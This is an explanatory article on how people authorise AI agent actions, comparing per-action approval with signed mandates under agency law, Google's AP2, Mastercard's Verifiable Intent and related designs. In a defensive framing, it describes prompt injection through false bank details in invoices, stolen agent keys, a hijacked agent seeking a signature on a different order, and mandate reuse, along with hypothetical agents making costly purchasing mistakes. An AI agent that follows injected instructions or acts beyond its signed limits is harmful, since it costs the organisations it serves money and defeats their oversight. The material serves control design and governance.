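# Signing for AI agent actions: approval of each action or a mandate signed in advance, and who is liable

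## What it means to sign for an AI agent's action

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It can place an order, pay an invoice, file a tax return or change a database record. Organisations that use agents still want a person to answer for what the software does, and the traditional way to make someone answerable is to have them sign. The person can give a per-action signature, which approves one specific, fully stated action as the agent is about to take it. Or they can sign a mandate, which sets out in advance what the agent may do, within which limits and until when, and leave the agent to act within those terms.

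In an invented example, a food company's AI purchasing agent makes about 60 supplier payments a day, averaging €4,000 each, or about €1.2 million in a five-day week. The finance director is the company's senior signatory, the named person with authority to sign. She can review and sign each payment, which would take an hour a day at one minute per payment, or three hours at three minutes. Or she can sign a 30-day mandate that lets the agent pay only approved suppliers, up to €10,000 per payment and €1.5 million a week. Each of those limits is a constraint, a condition that a machine can check. By signing the mandate once, she would authorize about 1,300 payments over the 30 days, worth a little over €5 million.

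Now suppose the agent spends €9,600 on packaging trays for a product that the company has stopped making. The company cannot use the trays, but this is an error within the mandate because the purchase meets every constraint. The supplier is on the approved list, the amount is under €10,000 and the week's total stays within its limit.

A payment of €14,000 breaches the mandate because it exceeds the limit per payment. There may be nothing wrong with the purchase, and the finance director might have signed it if the agent had asked. The payment goes through only if nobody ran the check or the system ran it incorrectly.

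An intruder can also cause a payment, for instance by planting false bank details in an invoice that the agent reads or by stealing the agent's signing key. Nobody at the company wanted such a payment, whether it satisfies every constraint or violates several.

If the finance director signs every action, all three payments should reach her screen before any money leaves, and whether she catches them depends on what the screen shows and how carefully she looks. With no limits signed in advance, the €14,000 payment is a request like any other. Under the mandate, the check on constraints is the only one before a payment reaches the bank, and it can reliably catch only the €14,000 payment.

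The two arrangements are commonly called "human present" and "human not present", labels that follow the pattern of the card industry's "card present" and "card not present". Google popularised them with its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules that it launched in September 2025 with the backing of more than 60 merchants and financial institutions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Agent Payments Protocol provides a framework for AI* (2025). Google did not coin them, as the payments blog t2impact (2025) was already writing of a "Human Not Present economy" that May. The labels can mislead, since a human signs in both cases. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the "present" human sees and approves the exact purchase, while the "not present" human has approved a set of constraints.

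### The jobs of a signature

A signature on paper serves several functions at once, and the people who drafted electronic commerce law had to separate them. The United Nations guide to its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce says that a signature identifies a person, gives certainty that this person took part in the act of signing, and associates the person with the content of a document. Depending on the document, it might also attest to an intent to be bound by a contract, or to someone's presence at a given place and time.

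A signature for an agent's action can serve five purposes: to identify the signer, show assent, attribute the act to the organisation, certify that somebody checked something, and protect the content against later change. A mandate involves two signatures, one on the mandate itself and one that the agent's software adds to each action with its own cryptographic key, the agent key.

| Job | Per-action signature | Mandate |
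|---|---|---|
| Identify the signer | Points to the finance director for each payment | Points to the finance director for the limits, and to the agent key for each payment |
| Show assent | Covers this payment on these terms | Covers any payment that meets the constraints |
| Attribute the act | Links the payment to the company through a named person | Links it through the agent key, then the mandate, then the named person |
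| Certify a check | Can vouch for this invoice and these goods | Can vouch for the choice of suppliers and limits |
| Fix the content | Fixes supplier, amount and account | Fixes the limits; the agent key's signature fixes each payment |

Certification is the easiest of these to lose. The *Delegation of Authority Policy* (2026) of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, is unusually explicit about what a signer certifies. Anyone who signs a banking transaction there implicitly represents that the funds are available and that the transaction is within their own scope and dollar limit. They also represent, based on first-hand knowledge or satisfactory documents, that the transaction is appropriate, for example that the supplier has delivered the goods or that the payment matches the contract.

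A finance director who signs a single payment for trays is in a position to vouch for their delivery, whether or not she has checked it. When she signs a mandate on the first of the month, she cannot vouch for the delivery of goods the agent has yet to order. The company has to get that assurance elsewhere. It could let the agent pay only against a matching delivery note, or have the warehouse manager sign for receipt. If it does neither, nobody has certified anything about the goods, and the gap is hard to notice because every payment still carries a valid signature.

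### Digital signatures and hashes

The signatures in these systems are mostly digital signatures, which work differently from a scanned signature or a typed name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets out the method in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). Each signatory has a private key, which they keep secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. To sign a document, the software uses a hash function to condense it into a short string, called a hash or message digest, and then computes the signature from the hash and the private key. The recipient computes the hash again from the document they received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches.

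If someone changes the limit in the finance director's mandate from €10,000 to €100,000 after she has signed, the new hash will not match the signed one and verification will fail. If verification succeeds, the recipient can show the result to a third party, such as a court, as evidence that she signed. NIST calls this non-repudiation, but says only that the signatory cannot "easily" deny the signature later.

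The mathematics therefore establishes what was signed and goes most of the way towards identifying who signed it, but the test shows only that somebody used the finance director's private key. A handwritten signature comes from a particular hand, whereas the link between a key and a person depends on how the company issued the key and who else can get at it. NIST says the security of the whole system depends on keeping private keys secret, and warns that conforming to the standard does not make a given implementation secure. An intruder who steals the agent key can produce signatures that pass every test.

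A hash makes any later change to an order detectable, even if the order is for the wrong trays. The mathematics doesn't establish that anyone assented to the order or certified it.

### Authority and ratification

The law of agency, the rules about acting on someone else's behalf, determines whether a signature binds the company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the principal agrees to let the agent act for them under their control, and the agent agrees to do so. Kleinberger (2011) concludes that a computer program therefore cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as an intermediary. "Agent" thus has two meanings in this field. At the food company, the company is the principal, the finance director is its legal agent, and the AI purchasing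 agent is, on this view, an instrument through which they act. Lawyers can apply the rules below to the software only by analogy with a human buyer.

Actual authority is power that the principal gave the agent. Under the American Law Institute's test, it depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated. Apparent authority is power that outsiders may reasonably infer from what the principal said or did, whether or not the principal gave it.

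In the case of the €14,000 payment, suppose the company has told its suppliers that its purchasing system handles all orders, and the system has paid invoices above €10,000 before. The company's own words and conduct then give a supplier who receives a €14,000 order fair grounds for thinking it genuine. The order may well bind the company even though the mandate forbade it. A supplier who had seen the €10,000 limit would have no such grounds. In the case of the intruder's payment, the company may have made no statement that anyone could rely on, but the Restatement also makes a person liable, in some circumstances, for carelessly letting others believe that a transaction was on that person's account. Payment and contract rules also affect who finally bears the loss.

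Authority also ends differently for a person and for a mandate. A human agent's actual authority lapses when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. A buyer who hears that the company has dropped a product loses the authority to order trays for it, even if nobody has withdrawn that authority. A mandate doesn't lapse this way unless someone manages to write the condition into it as a constraint, which is how the order for the wrong packaging gets through. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the mandate expires after 30 days, or the finance director cancels it early, a supplier who has no reason to know may still be entitled to rely on it.

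A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act after the event. The American Law Institute defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", with the effect that the act counts as authorised from the start. If the finance director finds the €14,000 payment the next morning, decides that the goods are useful and approves it, the company is in the same position as if she had signed beforehand.

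Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was in charge of drafting the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that a principal who ratifies an agent's action must know all the material facts and make clear which conduct it is adopting. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision to approve". DeMott gives the example of a Colorado lawyer who settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a state bar fund, and the insurer argued that by doing so he had ratified the settlement. The court would not treat this as clear ratification, because nothing the client had signed linked the fund's payment to the settlement. But a court may infer consent from silence when a principal keeps the benefit of what the agent did,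 so a company that uses the €14,000 of goods in production weakens its case for disowning the order.

Consent in advance can be much looser. DeMott notes that it need not be given deal by deal and may cover everything the agent does on the principal's behalf. A finance director can therefore validly authorise 1,300 payments she has never seen, but she would have trouble ratifying a batch of unauthorised ones by signing a total at the end of the month. These are common-law rules, mainly American, and DeMott finds that other legal systems differ on several details.

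### Who decides, and in which document

The finance director does not normally make this choice alone. Her power to sign anything comes from the organisation, usually through a delegation-of-authority schedule, in which the board sets out who may commit the organisation to what, and up to what amount. The University of Otago's *Schedule of Financial Delegations* (2025), which the university's council approved in December 2025, is typical. It sets separate limits for capital spending, operating spending and contracts, and allows the vice-chancellor to sign contracts of up to NZ$7.5 million.

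Under the Vector Institute's more detailed schedule, the board keeps some matters for itself, including all purchases and sales of real property. The chief executive signs most contracts below C$2.5 million and may delegate further. Vice-presidents can approve budgeted purchases of up to C$10,000, and an events manager can approve up to C$3,000. The schedule also covers job offers, data-sharing agreements and investments, so it would apply to an agent that did any of those things as well as to one that pays suppliers.

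The institute requires two authorised people to sign every payment. Junior staff cannot sign payments of C$20,000 or more, and for payments of C$1.5 million or more, one of the two signatories must normally be the board's chair, treasurer or secretary. At the food company, a two-person rule would require 120 signatures a day for 60 payments. The institute also prohibits signing with rubber stamps or other mechanical devices, and only the person to whom the bank assigned an access code may use it. An agent that logged in with the finance director's code would break that rule. Giving the agent its own key avoids the problem, if the schedule allows for one.

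Changing such a document involves several departments. Virginia Commonwealth University's papers for a February 2026 board committee (VCU (2026)) describe a revision of its policy on signing authority. The president's office was responsible for the draft, which the compliance office and the university's lawyers reviewed in December 2025. The draft went to public comment and a policy committee in January, and still had to go to the university council, the president's cabinet and the governing board. In a company, the equivalents would be finance, risk, legal and the board.

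Advisers now urge boards to bring AI agents into this system. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for Australian directors, recommends authority matrices for agents like those for staff. It also recommends "bright lines" that no agent may cross alone, and a written record of which actions need human approval and which need only monitoring. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) describes a move from approving each step to supervising the results, and says responsibility stays with management and the board. Both firms sell this kind of advice, so their guides show what boards are being told but are weaker evidence of what boards have done.

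A schedule written for people leaves open at least one question about mandates, which is whether a limit applies to each payment or to the total. Suppose the food company's schedule lets the finance director release payments of up to €50,000. Each payment under her mandate is at most €10,000, which is within her power. But the mandate as a whole releases more than €5 million, which in many organisations would need the board's approval. Some schedules apply limits to cumulative amounts for certain purposes. The Vector Institute board, for example, must approve any disposal of assets that "individually or cumulatively" exceeds C$25,000. If the food company's board has not settled which way to count, the finance director's authority to sign the mandate is in doubt, and so is the authority for every payment the agent makes under it.

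## How each kind of signature is made and checked

Version 0.2 of AP2 sets out both kinds of signature step by step. It divides the work among five roles, and one company may play several of them. The shopping agent, here the food company's purchasing agent, finds the goods and places the order. The merchant is the supplier. The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, holds the company's means of payment and releases it for approved purchases. The merchant payment processor collects the money for the supplier. The trusted surface is a screen with no language model behind it, where the finance director sees what she is about to sign.

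The screen has to be separate because AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. The agent still carries most of the records between the parties, so each party uses signatures and hashes to detect whether the agent has altered them.

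AP2 has two kinds of mandate. An open mandate holds signed limits that many transactions could satisfy, and a closed mandate is the signed record of one exact transaction. Each kind comes as a pair, made up of a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the company buys, and the agent shows it to the supplier. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and the agent shows it to the credential provider, which may share it with the card network. The finance director therefore signs a pair of open mandates to give approval in advance, or a pair of closed ones to approve a single purchase.

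### The direct mode

Suppose the agent is about to order the €9,600 of packaging trays and the supplier's system supports AP2. AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the sequence for the direct mode, which AP2 also calls "human present".

The agent assembles an order with the supplier. The supplier's system returns a checkout, the final order with items and prices, and signs it with the supplier's key as a commitment to fulfil it. The agent picks a means of payment, drafts the two closed mandates and sends them to the trusted surface. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a companion standard for online shopping, requires the platform to verify the supplier's signature before showing the checkout to the buyer. The finance director reads the details and proves who she is, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both closed mandates with her key.

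| Record | Main contents | Key that signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Packaging trays, €9,600 | Supplier's key |
| Closed checkout mandate | The checkout and its hash | Finance director's key |
| Closed payment mandate | The same hash, the supplier as payee, €9,600, the company's means of payment | Finance director's key |

The shared hash ties both mandates to this one order. It also keeps the order private, because the card network can see the hash without seeing what the company bought. The supplier's signature on the checkout has to contain a random element, or somebody could work out the order by hashing likely orders until one matched.

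The agent now passes the closed payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token. The agent sends the token and the closed checkout mandate to the supplier. The supplier compares the hash with that of its latest version of the order, so an order that changed after the finance director signed will fail this check. The payment processor then checks that the payment belongs to this checkout and collects the money. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt.

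All these checks test integrity, meaning that the order the company pays for is the one the finance director's key signed. They don't test whether €9,600 is too much or whether the company still needs trays, and the €14,000 payment would also go through if she signed it. Her own reading of the screen is the only check on whether the purchase makes sense. The documentation's example screen, for the purchase of an "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit" at $150, shows the merchant's name, the total and a table of items. A similar screen would show her the trays, the quantity and the price, but not that the company has stopped making the product the trays were for.

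In the same example, the agent sends the text to display and the mandates to sign as two separate items. A hijacked agent could try to display one order and get a signature on another, so the trusted surface needs to check that the text matches the mandates.

AP2 allows two kinds of key to count as the finance director's. In the first arrangement, an outside issuer that the other parties trust gives her a credential, and her device signs with the key attached to it. In the second, the software vendor that provides the agent obtains her consent on its own screen, then signs with its own key. That signature identifies the vendor, so the supplier has to take the vendor's word that she agreed. AP2 requires the vendor to keep this key out of the agent's reach, but an organisation that wants to trace every signature to a named person still has good reason to prefer the first arrangement.

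### The autonomous mode

In the autonomous mode, or "human not present", the finance director signs once and the agent signs each purchase. She reviews an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate on the trusted surface, which signs them with her key. Under AP2 the agent drafts the limits in these mandates, so she needs to read them as carefully as she would an order. Both mandates include the agent's public key, and only software that holds the matching private key can use them.

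When the agent later goes to buy the trays, the supplier signs a checkout as before. The agent then drafts the closed mandates, signs them with the agent key, and presents each one with the open mandate that authorises it.

| Record | Main contents | Key that signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Approved suppliers, agent's public key, expiry | Finance director's key |
| Open payment mandate | Approved suppliers, €10,000 per payment, total budget, permission for repeat use, agent's public key, expiry, hash of the open checkout mandate | Finance director's key |
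| Checkout | Packaging trays, €9,600 | Supplier's key |
| Closed checkout mandate | The checkout and its hash, hash of the open checkout mandate | Agent key |
| Closed payment mandate | Hash of the checkout, the supplier as payee, €9,600, hash of the open payment mandate | Agent key |

Each party that receives a pair first checks the chain of signatures, from the finance director's key to the agent key, and then the hashes. Next, it tests the closed mandate against every constraint in the open one. AP2 requires every party to do this in deterministic code, which gives the same answer every time, even if the party uses language models for the rest of its business. The program must treat any constraint it does not recognise as failed. Anyone may define new constraints, so if programs skipped unfamiliar ones, a limit that the finance director had signed would have no effect at any supplier with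 older software.

The €14,000 payment passes most of these tests, since the supplier is on the approved list and the signatures and hashes are all valid. It fails when the credential provider compares the amount with the maximum in the open payment mandate. The provider refuses to issue a token, so the supplier cannot collect the money. The order for the trays passes every test. The open mandate lists suppliers, amounts and dates, but it contains nothing a program could use to check whether the trays are useful.

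The next step after the refusal depends on the error the credential provider returns. If the provider reports that it could not resolve a constraint, the agent can ask the finance director to sign the purchase herself (a step-up). If the provider reports that the mandate does not approve the action, the attempt ends. Simply exceeding the limit seems to fall under the second error, though the wording leaves some room for the first. The agent can still start again in the direct mode and ask her to sign for €14,000.

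The supplier does not check the amount against the limit and will not normally see the limit. The agent shows the supplier only the checkout mandate, and under AP2 it is to disclose no more of an open mandate than each check needs. This protects the company's bargaining position, since a supplier who knew the agent could spend €10,000 might charge more. But it may weaken the company's position on apparent authority, because the supplier never saw the limit.

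The documentation argues that even if an attacker misleads the model into bad purchases, the constraints keep the worst case "strictly bounded". This is true, but the bound under the finance director's mandate is €1.5 million a week, payable to approved suppliers. The documentation also suggests having deterministic code hold the agent key and check each closed mandate before signing it, so that the model can request a signature without holding the key.

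### Limits on reuse

An open mandate is worth stealing because many transactions can satisfy it. AP2 therefore recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent complete its task. The sample open mandates in the documentation last one hour. A purchasing agent that works all month might well need the full 30 days, so the recommendation protects the food company less than it protects someone buying a pair of shoes.

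AP2 also forbids the agent to present an open mandate again until it has a signed receipt showing that the previous attempt was rejected. Otherwise, an agent with permission to buy two concert tickets could buy two from each of several sellers. The agent's own software is mainly responsible for preventing this reuse. Credential providers, card networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. The language model must not be able to tamper with the receipts.

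This suits a single errand, but the food company needs one signature to cover about 1,300 payments. AP2's *Payment Mandate* provides a constraint called agent recurrence, which allows repeat use at a set frequency or on demand. It also provides a budget that caps the total. Whoever checks the budget has to keep a running total of earlier payments.

AP2's budget covers the whole life of the open mandate, so the finance director has no standard way to write her limit of €1.5 million a week into a 30-day mandate. She could sign a new mandate every week, which would take five signatures over the 30 days. Or she could sign once with a budget of about €6.4 million, but a hijacked agent could then spend the whole sum in the first few days. The company could also define its own weekly constraint, but every credential provider that did not recognise it would refuse the payment.

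The checkout side is less developed. Version 0.2 defines two constraints, a list of permitted merchants and a list of permitted items with quantities. A single order must satisfy the whole list of items, because the designers have not yet settled how to split a list across several orders without allowing duplicates. The finance director therefore cannot sign a month's shopping list and let the agent buy the items in separate orders. She would probably leave out the item list, which would remove the only standard constraint on what the agent buys. The checkout side also has no recurrence constraint, so it is unclear whether a supplier may accept the same open checkout mandate for a second order.

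Other details show that this is an early version. The documentation defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but its example uses 100.50. If the company writes 1,000,000 to mean €10,000 and the credential provider's program reads it as euros, the limit per payment becomes €1 million. AP2's own verification steps also do not check whether the signer has cancelled the mandate early, so if the finance director changes her mind on the tenth day, she has to rely on the agent's software to stop using it.

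### What changed from version 0.1

Version 0.1 of AP2, which Google launched in September 2025, arranged the records differently. A cart mandate recorded the exact purchase that a user approved in person. An intent mandate was for purchases made in the user's absence, and contained the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language, along with details such as product categories and an expiry time. A separate payment mandate showed the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether a human was present. Version 0.1 described the intent mandate but supported only purchases made with the user present. Support for purchases in the user's absence was planned for version 1.x but arrived in version 0.2.

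The move from intent mandates to open mandates changed who interprets the user's wishes. In version 0.1, which used intent mandates, the merchant read the user's description and decided whether it was clear enough. In the specification's example, a user wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. Three of the seller's seat types qualify, and the seller can either make the user come back and choose or supply the cheapest. In version 0.2, programs compare values in the closed mandate with limits in the open one, and the published record formats have no field for a description. Merchants can still insist on confirmation if they are unsure.

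The change makes the outcome predictable, and the merchant no longer has to guess what "a reasonable price" means. It also removes the place where the finance director might have written "packaging for products we currently make". The practical loss may be small, since a supplier would rarely have known whether an order fitted that description, but the signed record would have included it.

### Verifiable Intent

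Mastercard and Google developed a second format, Verifiable Intent. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced it for Mastercard in March and included agents that manage an organisation's procurement among its uses. The specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), is a draft, version 0.1. It arranges the signatures in three layers, and each layer names the key that may sign the next.

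| Layer | Key that signs it | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider's key | User's identity, last four digits of the card, user's public key | About 1 year |
| 2, immediate mode | User's key | Final order and payment details | About 15 minutes |
| 2, autonomous mode | User's key | Constraints and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, autonomous mode only | Agent key | Final order and payment details | About 5 minutes |

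The immediate mode corresponds to AP2's direct mode and needs only two layers. Layer 2 names no agent key, so the agent can forward the purchase but cannot decide anything. In the autonomous mode, the agent signs two records in layer 3, a payment record for the card network and a checkout record for the merchant. Both contain the same hash, so neither can be used for a different purchase.

Layer 1 identifies the user's key. The credential provider vouches for that key, and a merchant who trusts the provider can follow the chain from the key to the agent.

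The lifetimes are specific, whereas AP2 advises keeping the expiry short. If the finance director approves an order in the immediate mode before lunch, the agent cannot use her approval in the afternoon. Her 30-day mandate is the longest the autonomous mode allows. Layer 3 records expire within five minutes, so a stolen one is nearly useless, but an intruder who has the agent key can keep signing new records until layer 2 expires.

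Verifiable Intent would treat the two test payments as AP2 does. Programs check the amount, the payee and the merchant when the agent makes the purchase, which stops the €14,000 payment. The specification treats product names, brands, colours and sizes as background information. The finance director could describe the trays she wants, and her description would accompany the signature, but no program would enforce it.

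A draft posted with the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, would let a mandate depend on conditions outside the transaction, such as the state of a market or a wallet. Signed statements would attest to those conditions. In principle, "this product is still in production" could be such a condition if someone at the food company kept a signed list of current products up to date.

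### Standardisation under the FIDO Alliance

On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced that it would develop standards for agent-initiated commerce from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Google announced version 0.2 of AP2 together with its donation of the protocol to the alliance. The alliance's payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is to write the specifications. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says the parties use AP2 to define and communicate what an agent may do, and Verifiable Intent to prove it. The two formats overlap more than his description suggests, since both let a user sign constraints and name an agent key.

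Neither is a finished standard. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes them as contributions that the working group will evaluate and develop further. In August 2026 Google's documentation still described version 0.2 of AP2. In September the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the "work ahead" includes letting merchants verify an agent's authority and letting users revoke it at any time. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has asked for comments on its own draft framework for card payments by agents. A company that builds on version 0.2 today should expect to change its records later. AP2 mandate types have a version number in their names to allow for such changes.

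### Actions other than payments

An agent that edits a database or publishes software has no merchant to sign a checkout and no credential provider to refuse a token. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes open and closed mandates in general terms and lets others define new types, but the types in version 0.2 cover only checkouts and payments. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), published in November, addresses such actions more directly, with a design for agents that write code and run cloud services. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation and reports no measurements of how well it works, and the security analysis is informal.

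Ganesan starts from the problem that such agents usually use a developer's passwords and access tokens. Anyone who steals these can use them from any machine, and the service cannot distinguish the agent from the developer. In the proposed design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, and the agent must request each signature from it. The software that runs the agent, rather than the model, supplies the address of the service, so an attacker who manipulates the model cannot obtain a signature that works at another site.

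In Ganesan's scheme, a person signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey. When someone logs in to a website with a passkey, their device signs a random challenge from the site. The scheme replaces this challenge with the hash of the mandate, so existing devices can sign mandates without changes. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need human approval each time, an expiry date, and whether the agent may pass a narrower task to another agent.

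The authenticator then signs a record for every action, with two flags. The "mb" flag means that the agent is acting within its mandate, and "ha" means that a human approved this specific action. For example, the finance director's mandate might also let the food company's agent edit records in the supplier database, but require her approval for any change to bank details.

| Action | Within the mandate | Human approved this action |
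|---|---|---|
| Update a supplier's telephone number | Yes | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | Yes, with the finance director's signature on this change |
| Delete a supplier, which the mandate does not permit | The authenticator refuses to sign | Her approval is not requested |

For the change to the bank details, the authenticator sends a summary to her phone. Her passkey signs a hash of the whole record, so an intruder cannot reuse her approval for a different account number. The record shows what she approved in person and what she allowed in advance. In AP2, a reader has to infer this from whose key signed the closed mandate.

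The service that receives the request checks it in a fixed order. It first confirms that nobody has revoked the agent's credential, a step missing from AP2's own list. It then checks that the request is for its own address, that the challenge is fresh and that the signature is valid. It also checks that a counter in the record has gone up since the last request, because an unchanged counter suggests that someone has copied the key. It next checks the mandate's hash and expiry, the action itself and the security of the agent's hardware. If the action needs human approval, the service checks for that last. If every check passes, it gives the agent a short-lived access token.

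Human approval also has a different effect in the two systems. In AP2, if the finance director signs the €14,000 payment in the direct mode, her signature is sufficient despite the €10,000 limit. In Ganesan's design, the mandate must already permit any action she approves. To approve larger payments, she would have to permit them in the mandate from the start and mark everything above €10,000 as needing her approval. A payment the mandate didn't permit would fail even with her signature, unless she first signed a new mandate.

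## The case for a person signing every action

The most cautious way to use an agent is to have a person sign each action before the agent completes it. The food company's agent finds the packaging trays, agrees the price and fills in the payment, then waits until the finance director has seen the order and signed it. The case for working this way rests mostly on what a person can agree to and answer for, so much of it would still apply to a very good agent.

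When the finance director signs the order for trays, she agrees to pay €9,600 to a particular supplier for a stated quantity of goods. Under the mandate, she would have agreed to the order without seeing it. Signing when the order is placed also lets her use what she has learned since the mandate would have been signed. She may have been in the meeting on Tuesday where the company dropped the product. A mandate's constraints cover only the objections somebody thought of in advance, whereas a person looking at an order can object for any reason, including one that has just occurred to her. The company therefore has a fair chance of stopping the order for the wrong trays.

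A person who signs every action can stop a harmful one before it takes effect. This matters most when the action is hard to undo. A bank transfer to an intruder's account may be unrecoverable within minutes, and it may be just as hard to undo the deletion of a database with no backup or a dismissal letter that has reached the employee. A mandate can limit the size of such a mistake, and an audit can find it afterwards, but neither lets a person refuse the action at the time. The argument is much weaker for actions the company can easily reverse, such as updating a supplier's telephone number.

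If the payment turns out to be wrong, the person who saw and signed it is responsible. Under a mandate, the finance director is responsible for the limits, a colleague may be responsible for the list of approved suppliers, and a vendor for the software, so each can truthfully say that their own part was in order. Someone who signed the tray order itself would find that much harder to say, and holding her responsible seems fair because she had the chance to refuse.

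Finally, a person's approval of an order does not depend on how the agent interpreted its instructions. An agent working under a mandate has to decide which purchases serve the company's purpose, and it may misunderstand. If a person signs the final order, a misunderstanding does no damage as long as she notices it before signing. An attacker who has hidden instructions in an invoice can change what the agent proposes, but still needs her signature.

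Approving each action protects a person only as far as they can see the mistakes or think to ask about them. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that removes the checked bags without notice. A parent who had to approve each booking would see the dates and could well catch the first mistake. They would catch the other two only if the screen showed the hotel's location and the missing bags, or if they thought to ask.

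### Who requires it now

OpenAI adopted this rule for purchases when it launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, at first only for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. The wallet lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, pay merchants for a user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that keeps card details from agents and "requires a security check for every purchase".

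People who use ChatGPT Wallet only have to enter their card details the first time. Whenever an agent wants to buy something, the wallet shows them what is in the order, what it costs and which card will pay, and they approve it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. Only then does the card network issue a payment token, a substitute for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so an agent that skips the approval has no token to pay with. AP2's direct mode works in much the same way.

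OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on the day of the launch, make users responsible for whatever their agents do on their behalf, including transactions. Users must set appropriate limits, review the agent's actions, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. These duties apply to agents generally, whether or not the user saw a particular action. For purchases through the wallet, the approval rule at least gives users a chance to see what they will be responsible for. The wallet also preserves the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, so users who approve a purchase can still seek a refund in some cases.

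OpenAI does not present the rule as permanent. It expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within spending limits, purchase categories or time periods, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Visa likewise thought most agent purchases would at first involve a notification asking the consumer to approve, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Wagman thinks the safeguard will not last and should not, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just "a faster checkout button".

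These companies therefore seem to regard approval of every purchase as a sensible way to start, which is weaker support than if they thought it right in principle. They also serve consumers, and someone who buys a few things a week loses almost no time by touching a fingerprint reader for each purchase. Approving each of the food company's 60 payments a day would take much more time.

In March 2026, news outlets reported that Amazon had introduced a comparable rule for software, which Amazon denies. Its retail website had suffered four high-severity incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Roytburg (2026),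 in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds details from internal documents obtained by CNBC, in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon published its reply on 11 March, according to Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a critical commentary on the company's public statements. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved such a tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread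 further than they should have. The company said it had since updated its internal guidance.

Both accounts could be true if Treadwell proposed a rule that the company then dropped or softened into a recommendation. Either way, the episode is poor evidence that a large company has settled on human sign-off. Amazon's own version is also awkward for supporters of human sign-off, because an engineer already stood between the AI tool and the website and acted on the tool's advice. A senior engineer might have caught the mistake, but only by questioning that advice, which the first engineer did not do.

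### Payments in Europe and court filings in America

European payment law comes close to requiring a person to sign every payment. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments that a payer initiates. Payers must prove who they are with at least two of the following: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For remote payments, the authentication must also link the transaction to a specific amount and payee, which banks call dynamic linking.

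The European Commission's technical standards of 2018 require that the payer see the amount and the payee. Approving the payment produces an authentication code that is valid only for that amount and payee. Suppose the finance director approves €9,600 for the tray supplier in her banking app. An intruder who then raises the amount to €96,000 or substitutes another payee needs a new approval from her.

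The link covers less than a closed mandate in AP2, which also fixes the contents of the order. But it establishes that the payer's approval must be tied to one payment, in addition to proof of the payer's identity, and this principle matters for agents.

The same standards relax the principle in several places. For example, a payer can approve a batch of payments with a single code tied to the total and the listed payees. The finance director could approve a whole day's payments with one code tied to the €240,000 total and the suppliers' names. The code would no longer fix the amount for each supplier, so moving €5,000 from one supplier to another would not by itself invalidate it.

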